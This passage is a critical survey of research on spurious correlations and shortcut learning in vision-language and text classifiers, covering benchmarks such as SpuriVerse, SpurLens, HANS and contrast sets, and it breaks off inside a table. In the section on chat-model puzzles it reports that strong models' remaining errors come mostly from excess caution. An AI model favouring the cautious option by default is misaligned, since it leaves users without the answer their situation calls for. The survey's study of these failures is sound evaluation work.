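SpuriVerse, which Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, introduced, covers many kinds of cue instead of only backgrounds. (This is not the group that studied spurious tool use.) It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Yang and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong.
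2. They asked GPT-4o which errors might come from a spurious correlation and what the misleading feature was. This left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers kept 194 of them.
3. GPT-4o wrote two short scene descriptions for each question. Both had the same right answer, but only one included the misleading feature.
4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, drew ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched.
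5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all twenty pictures. The question stayed in if at least one model scored at least 30 points higher without the misleading feature.

This left 124 questions. In one example from the paper, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunlight, and a model may wrongly answer that it is raining. The matching pictures show sunny scenes with and without an umbrella, so "sunny" is the correct answer for all of them.

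The right answer stays the same within each pair, as required, but more than the cue changes, because the generator draws every picture from scratch, with different people, streets and light. Averaging over ten pictures removes some of this variation. There is also no control edit, so a model might do worse with the umbrella partly because the scene contains one more object.

Some questions also pass the filter by luck, since 30 points is a difference of only three pictures. If the feature has no effect, and a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each picture right, it will still score at least three pictures higher without the feature about 11% of the time. With three independent models, at least one will do so about 30% of the time. At that rate, about 57 of the 194 questions would have passed even if none of the features mattered. Since 124 passed, many of the effects must be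 real, but probably not all of them.

Yang and colleagues also use "spurious correlation" broadly. In a third of the questions, the misleading feature is an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. In another 37%, it is the most prominent thing in the picture. A few questions involve things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person, but most researchers would not call this kind of confusion a shortcut.

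### Hard items and the selection effect

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on 1,240 ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table lists the accuracy of eight of the models.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
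| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, largely because of how Yang and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so GPT-4o would have scored zero if it had repeated all its answers. It scored 15.3% because it changed some answers and got 19 of the 124 questions right. Even a model that used no shortcuts and made only random errors would score zero if it were retested on the questions it had got wrong and repeated its answers.

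This selection lowers other models' scores to the extent that they make the same mistakes as GPT-4o. It also distorts the ranking, as GPT-4o tied for last on the original photographs but came third on the generated pictures, behind o4-mini and o3.

The scores also don't measure how common shortcuts are. The 124 questions make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions it answered. These shares may be too low, since the screening presumably discarded some real shortcuts that were hard to confirm. The search also started from errors, so it missed every question where a shortcut led to the right answer, and a shortcut that works on average leads to the right answer most of the time.

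The generated pictures are better evidence because they were new to GPT-4o, but they were also selected, since three of the tested models were used to filter the questions. The cleanest evidence comes from the 12 models not used in the filter, such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 30 to 50 points lower on the generated pictures than on ordinary questions. The misleading feature doesn't explain this whole gap, because the ordinary questions differ in other ways too. A fairer comparison would use accuracy on the ten matching pictures without the feature.

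### Warning the model, and retraining it

Yang and colleagues tried two prompts on GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first asked for step-by-step reasoning and raised accuracy on the generated pictures by 5 to 8 points. The second warned the model about spurious features and asked it to describe them before answering. It raised accuracy on the generated pictures by 15 to 23 points and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 2 points. No model got above 58.1% on the generated pictures, so Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution.

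The warning helped more than that conclusion might suggest, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Llama-3.2-11B scored 29.8% on the generated pictures with the plain prompt in this experiment and 42.6% in the main one. Gains on the original photographs are even harder to interpret, because when a model is tested on a collection of its own errors, almost anything that changes its answers will raise its score.

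They then fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. Each test used about 25 unseen shortcuts, and the results are averages over five ways of dividing the data.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen-2.5-7B: unseen originals | Qwen-2.5-7B: ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen originals | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
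| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on the generated pictures raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on unseen shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look past dominant cues in general, and that they rely on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions correctly.

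Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models learned a new shortcut. In every generated training picture, a conspicuous feature points to the wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid whatever answer the most conspicuous feature suggests. This would work on unseen questions of the same kind but fail on ordinary ones, where the conspicuous feature usually suggests the right answer. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help to tell the two explanations apart.

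Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the model will be used for. If a share $s$ of its questions were like those in SpuriVerse, Qwen-2.5-7B's average accuracy would rise only if

$$43.2\,s > 14.0\,(1-s),$$

which means that $s$ must exceed about 24%. A developer who cares most about the worst group might accept the loss anyway.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrained the image network itself. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds, averaged the resulting representations, and trained the network to produce that average whatever the background. A linear classifier on top of the retrained network got more than 90% of the worst group in Waterbirds right, even when the background always matched the bird in the classifier's training data. However, the pictures used to retrain the network were made in much the same way as Waterbirds,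 from the same sources of birds and backgrounds.

High scores on artificial pictures can be misleading. In one of their checks, they replaced the averaged targets with one arbitrary target for each class. The network still scored 90.2% in the worst group on artificial pictures, but it scored 11.7% on a real-world test. It had learned to ignore the backgrounds but had lost much of what it needed to recognise real animals.

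### Searching for cues automatically

Unlike SpuriVerse, which works back from errors to cues, *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts with possible cues and tests for errors. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks a large collection of photographs by how clearly they show each suggested cue. For the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, the model under test answers three versions of the question whether the object is present.

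If all the photographs contain the object, the difference in "yes" answers between the two ends measures how much the cue helps the model recognise it. If none do, the difference measures how often the cue leads the model to report an object that isn't there. Llama-3.2, for instance, recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. In pictures without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

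For each object, SpurLens reports the cue with the largest difference. The table gives average results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
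| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

(The figures are shares of "yes" answers, which are right in the first two columns and wrong in the last two.)

Qwen3.5-9B dates from February 2026, so this problem has not disappeared from newer models. But it is a small model, and the newest models in SpuriVerse are from 2025, so these results don't establish how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would do. They also don't show a trend within the Qwen family, because Qwen3.5-9B had a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL-7B on COCO but a larger one on ImageNet (13.8 points against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare models at all.

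SpurLens has its own selection effect because it reports the largest of many measured differences in recognition rate. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs, whatever else they show. With 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, the measured difference between the two ends has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The largest of ten independent differences would then average 6 or 7 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and report that the effects are statistically significant, but the recognition gaps are probably still exaggerated. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring its effect on the other half would remove this bias.

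Chance explains less of the false reports, because they are so rare without the cue. Faulty labels are a bigger concern for these reports. A photograph of a bird feeder labelled as having no bird may contain one that the annotators missed, and this mistake is more likely in photographs of feeders than of kitchens. Hosseini and colleagues excluded three kinds of object that COCO's annotators often failed to label.

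They also deleted the image patches that contained the object. Qwen2-VL-7B still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO pictures with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. Both rates are far higher than for photographs that never contained the object, perhaps because the gap keeps the object's outline or because pictures with missing patches are unfamiliar to the model. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of reliance on the cue than either rate alone.

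Prompting did little to help. A prompt to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds made all three models tested report absent objects more often when the cue was present. LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to describe the picture first lowered the rate to 5.6%, but mostly because it became less likely to answer "yes". It also recognised fewer of the objects that were there, with its rate in pictures without the cue falling from 85.2% to 72.0%.

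This seems to conflict with SpuriVerse, where a warning helped considerably, but the tasks differ. After a warning, a model that has confused an umbrella with rain can use the sky instead, but this doesn't help if the model has failed to detect a hydrant. Hosseini and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on an image encoder's representations and found average gaps of about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's on the same dataset. Part of the problem therefore arises before the language model processes the prompt.

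SpurLens starts from a list of cues proposed by GPT-4, so it can find only the cues on that list. *From What to How* (2025) instead searches inside CLIP for components that contribute more than expected to confident answers. People then inspect what each component responds to. This method found over 220 failures. Some were visual shortcuts, but others came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but less robust to ambiguous words and writing in the picture.

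*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to caption every picture and another to extract the objects, descriptions and settings from the captions. It then checks which of these are linked to the tested model's answers. The method can find associations that nobody proposed, but only with features that appear in a caption. It would be very unlikely to find the traces of compression and camera type that Ramos and colleagues detected, because captions don't mention them.

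## Counterexamples in text

A writer can sometimes reverse the right answer for a text by changing one word, whereas changing a cue in a photograph often disturbs the rest of the picture. Tests for shortcuts in text therefore tend to compare texts that look alike but have different right answers.

### Three suspect rules

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an early test of this kind. The task, as in MultiNLI, is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, but HANS merges the answers "contradicts" and "neither" into "does not follow", so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

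McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI used three rules, each narrower than the one above it in the table.

| Answer "follows" if the second sentence is | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the first (word overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of words from the first (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
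| a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These rules work well on the training data. In 2,419 MultiNLI training pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of them, so the overlap rule is right on 89% of these pairs. Even the exceptions may do little to steer a model away from the rule. In about half of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, answering "contradicts" whenever it finds that pattern.

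McCoy and colleagues generated the test sentences from templates. For example, the template "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" produces "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is paired with "The actor ran". Each rule has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. The nouns and verbs make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject a sentence for describing something absurd.

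They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. It got 84% of the MultiNLI test right, but its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the rules gave the right answer.

| Rule | Where the rule is right | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The average of these six figures is 55%, which would look like guessing if nobody had separated the two kinds of item.

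BERT misclassified every pair in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, although earlier research suggested that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the model's capacity. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, with no loss on MultiNLI.

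But BERT hadn't simply learned the grammar. In further runs, it trained without some of the templates in the added pairs and was then tested on them. It got all the left-out sentences with swapped subjects and objects right. On the left-out passives it scored 0%, both when it had trained only on passives that supported the second sentence and when it had trained only on passives that did not. It had apparently learned to give every passive the same answer.

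### Small edits by people

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the rules in advance, and their sentences are artificial. Another approach is to have people edit ordinary texts just enough to change the right answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to do this with 2,440 film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. In one review, a scene described as "one of the worst" in a sports film became "one of the wildest", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8.

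A linear classifier trained on the original reviews learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Editing a review to reverse its sentiment leaves the film's genre unchanged, so when the training set contains both versions of each review, these words appear equally often with both labels and no longer help predict the label.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier, originals | Linear classifier, revised | BERT, originals | BERT, revised |
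|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

A classifier that ignored the edited words would give each revised review the same answer as before and score only about 20%. The linear classifier scored 51.0%, near chance, so it must have used both the edited words and the unedited ones, which now indicated opposite labels. BERT lost only 5 points, so it relied much less on the unedited words.

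The linear classifier also failed when trained on revised reviews and tested on originals. This is expected if it relied on a genre shortcut, because "horror" goes with positive reviews after revision. The editors' style may also have contributed, since BERT could learn to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. But BERT learned more than this style when trained on both versions. Its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, compared with training on the same number of original reviews.

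The workers also edited pairs from SNLI, an older inference dataset. In one pair, the first sentence describes an older man with glasses, and the second, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. The revised second sentence, "The man wears glasses", follows from the first. BERT, fine-tuned on the full training set of about 500,000 pairs, got 90.4% of the original pairs right, 74.3% of those with a revised second sentence and 54.3% of those with a revised first sentence. The low score on revised first sentences is what one would expect if BERT answers largely from the second sentence. Tests with the first sentence removed can check this more directly.

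Replacing most of the original pairs in a training set of 8,300 with revised pairs raised accuracy on pairs with revised first sentences from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits only for testing. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item, most with a different right answer. Researchers who knew the dataset well, often its creators, wrote the edits without checking which ones a model got wrong. This avoids the selection by model error that distorts SpuriVerse.

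In one original film review, the director's efforts "add up to so very little". In the edited review, they "come to fruition", the promising premise is perfect and the copious gags are hilarious, while "offbeat humour abounds" in both. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on original reviews to 84.2% on edited ones. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of items for which a model gets every version right:

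$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{right on the original and all edits of item } i].$$

BERT's consistency was 77.8%. A model that ignored the edits would score zero, so BERT evidently noticed most of them.

A grammar parser did much worse. It had to identify which word a phrase attaches to. For example, "with local commanders" attaches to "talks" in "demanded talks with local commanders", but "with great urgency" attaches to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". The parser's consistency was 17.3%, which means that it usually chose the same attachment regardless of the phrase.

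Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only expose failures. A model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody wrote.

### Finding the patterns automatically

Human editors are expensive, and a drop in accuracy after their edits doesn't identify the pattern responsible. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to find candidate patterns and test them one by one:

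1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that answers yes or no for any text, such as "Do the two sentences share more than two words?"
2. The program runs this code on labelled examples. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label more often than it does without the pattern.
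4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. The classifier processes both versions of each text.

Two numbers matter here. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern $b$ goes with a label $y$ in the data:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid b)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,P(\text{not } y \mid \text{not } b)}.$$

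The other number shows whether the classifier depends on the pattern. It is the average change in the probability of that label when the edit turns $x$ into $x'$:

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x'_i) - p(y \mid x_i)\big].$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is statistically significant. On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and the program selected ten for testing. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. The table gives five examples, with BERT's changes in percentage points.

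| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
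| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first row supports the interpretation that word overlap leads BERT to answer "follows" on HANS. Every HANS pair has high word overlap, so HANS alone can't rule out that BERT tends to give that answer when sentences are unfamiliar. In the first row, reducing the overlap in MultiNLI's own sentences made BERT less likely to answer "follows".

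Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The change of −7.4 points is larger than some that passed the test, but the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there were probably too few examples to confirm the effect.

On two sets of film reviews, the classifier used none of the 13 patterns that were common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because the patterns were words such as "stupid" and "excellent", which express the reviewer's verdict. But they didn't test genre words such as "horror", so the result doesn't show that the classifier avoids shortcuts.

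In CivilComments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. This was the largest effect of all, yet an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but people still have to decide whether the pattern is a shortcut.

An audit found that 94 of 100 edits preserved the right answer, but GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once, so each measured effect may include the effects of other patterns. The method also can't find shortcuts in topic or style that can't be expressed in a line of code.

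The patterns were still useful for repairing models. One method trains the main model alongside a small classifier that receives only the patterns, and gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly more than Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human group labels.

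### Puzzles for chat models

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial chat model can count how often a cue appears with the right answer in its training data. So unless they are studying planted cues, such as sentence patterns tied to a subject area, researchers mostly have to rely on questions for which the usual answer is wrong.

The best-known example dates from February 2026, when a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking. That is usually good advice for such a short distance, but here the user has to drive because the car needs to be at the car wash.

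*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 such puzzles in 20 categories. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, and another is whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for a solution. Among eight models, accuracy ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The rental car puzzle's category was one of the two hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%, and GPT-4o got every puzzle in it wrong.

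Tang designed the puzzles to be trivially easy for people but has no formal human baseline. Every model failed the same three questions on every run, and without human answers it is hard to tell whether those questions are sound. The paper also reports ten runs per question but only 300 answers per model, which would be three runs per question.

A right answer can be misleading too. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it considers driving the safer recommendation in general. To separate these cases, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient option. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, for example by changing a couch that somebody has to move into a lamp. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement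 applies, and $p_R$ how often it does so when the requirement is gone, its selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always chooses the cautious option has a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of zero. The table gives the results for four of the ten models.

| | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
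| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same people's judgements to select the scenarios. The strongest models now handle most of these questions well, and most of their remaining errors come from excess caution. Problems like the car wash are an exception. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

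For seven open models, Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They measured each model's preference for walking as $s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$ and compared it with the preference in a question about going for coffee, where the distance really does matter. In every model,

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

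with a negative $\delta$. The need for the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount, but the distance still had its usual effect. If the need for the car had settled the matter, the distance would have had no effect. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did recommend driving at every distance. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so the shift was enough to change its answer.

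The prompt can greatly change how a model answers the original question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when its prompt was a short reasoning framework, and in none of 20 when the same framework was part of a longer production prompt. But a prompt that makes "drive" more likely on every question would also do well on this one. When Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

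*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark on which newer models score much lower. Its 1,145 questions are requests for help with impossible plans, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. However, Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had failed, so these scores don't show that models have become worse since BrainBench. The benchmark also has no matching questions with feasible plans, so it can't show whether a model recognised the problem or was merely inclined to object. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

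### What a failure on an edited item proves

A model that doesn't rely on a shortcut may still fail on an edited item because the edit made the problem harder or because the model had memorised the original.

Human scores are one way to check whether the edited texts are harder. When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on film reviews that others had edited, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while BERT's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a passage refers to, they lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so greater difficulty could explain a good part of the model's drop.

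The direction of a model's errors is often more informative than its overall accuracy. HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Crowd workers got 76% of it right, compared with 92% of MultiNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%). BERT averaged 97% when it followed and 12% when it didn't. This gap is consistent with a shortcut, which raises one figure and lowers the other, because difficulty alone should lower both.

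Wu and colleagues took cases in which models had recognised a problem but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the original task. The models often knew the fact, so in those cases, at least, they had failed to apply it. In other cases, a model might lack the relevant knowledge.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. MATH-Perturb, a set of altered mathematics problems, tests for it with two kinds of small edit to a problem's wording. The original method of solution still works after a simple edit, but a hard edit requires a different one. Earlier researchers had suggested that models fail on the hard edits because they reuse a method they have learned.

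Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, tested this by examining the models' written reasoning. A language model divided each solution into steps and labelled them with eleven kinds of mathematical move, such as splitting into cases, working backward or trying examples. If $u(h)$ and $v(h)$ are the shares of move $h$ in two solutions, and $m(h)$ is the average of the two shares, the difference between the solutions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

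$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h u(h)\log_2\frac{u(h)}{m(h)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_h v(h)\log_2\frac{v(h)}{m(h)}.$$

It is 0 for identical mixes of moves and 1 for mixes with no move in common. The last two columns compare solutions to the edited problems with solutions to the originals.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, simple edit | Accuracy, hard edit | $D$, simple edit | $D$, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
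| Qwen3-8B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 0.047 | 0.070 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0% | 95.0% | 71.0% | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 97.0% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 0.041 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7% | 58.3% | 31.3% | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 69.6% | 40.9% | 0.197 | 0.231 |

The simple edits changed accuracy by less than one point on average, which is evidence that the models had not merely memorised the answers. Accuracy was 10 to 29 points lower after the hard edits than after the simple ones. But the models' solutions also changed more after the hard edits, even in the first five steps, so the models were not just repeating their old solutions. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the problems had become harder.

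The models may still be reusing old methods, because the averages combine right and wrong solutions. Qwen3-8B solved 84% of the hard edits, so most of its change in approach could come from problems it got right, even if it applied the old method to many of those it got wrong. The mix of moves can also change without the method changing, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

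For each hard edit, researchers could also work out the answer that the original method would give and count how many of a model's wrong answers match it. Frequent matches would suggest that the model is reusing the original method, while scattered errors would suggest that it fails because the edited problems are difficult.

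## Tests that take away part of the input

BERT did poorly when Kaushik and colleagues rewrote the first sentence of SNLI pairs, which suggests that it may have answered largely from the second. Deleting the first sentence checks this more directly. Such a blind test removes the part of the input that the task is supposed to need, such as one sentence of a pair or the picture that a question is about. If a model still does clearly better than guessing, the rest of the input must contain clues to the answer, and a model could use the same clues to pass the ordinary test.

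### Guessing from the second sentence

To make the second sentences in SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two MultiNLI test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

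The clues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption is to add a negation or write that somebody is sleeping, so "nobody" and "sleeping" point to a contradiction. To write a sentence that follows from the caption, workers often made the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family", and these sentences tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences that language models wrote.

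Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences got 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs right and 72.7% of the hard ones. The easy and hard pairs are much like majority and minority groups, although some hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can create a new shortcut. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign that the answer is not "contradicts".

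### What the score says about models with the full input

A high blind score shows that the dataset contains a usable shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, which got 70% of SNLI right from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. They took pairs that a blind or word-counting model had got right and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one pair, the second sentence was about a girl riding her ox in a desert. They made it true by changing the first sentence from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara.

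A model that ignored the first sentence would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of the edited pairs wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs right, so it mostly used the first sentence. Its lowest score was 42%, on pairs where the answer changed from "might be true" to "follows". The clues in the second sentence may explain part of the drop from 91%, but the edited pairs may also be harder.

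A low blind score does not prove that a dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair. For example, A in the first sentence meant "follows" if the second contained B, "contradicts" if it contained F and "neither" if it contained D. As in the XOR model, neither code word carries any information about the answer alone, so a blind test on either sentence misses the code. A model that sees both sentences can use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

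SNLI also contains a natural example. A BERT classifier given only the second sentence of each pair was 70.1% accurate, and adding the last noun of the first sentence, an image caption, raised its accuracy to 74.6%. With the noun "camera", the classifier correctly answered that "The young boy is crying" contradicts the caption, probably because children in captions usually smile at cameras.

### Training on the test set

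An ordinary blind test of a vision-language model measures what the model can already answer without the picture. It may miss patterns that a model could learn from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for these patterns before they release a benchmark:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
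2. Fine-tune a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and right answers in four of the parts.
3. Have it answer the fifth part, and give each question $x$ a bias score $s(x)$. This is the probability the model assigns to the right option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer comes.
4. Repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
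5. Rewrite, rebalance or remove questions with high scores, then run the test again.

If $s_0(x)$ is the same model's score before fine-tuning, the average gain over $n$ questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[s(x) - s_0(x)\big].$$

This separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test questions. The table gives the results for Qwen2-7B. The last column uses a different measure, GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without the pictures.

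| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
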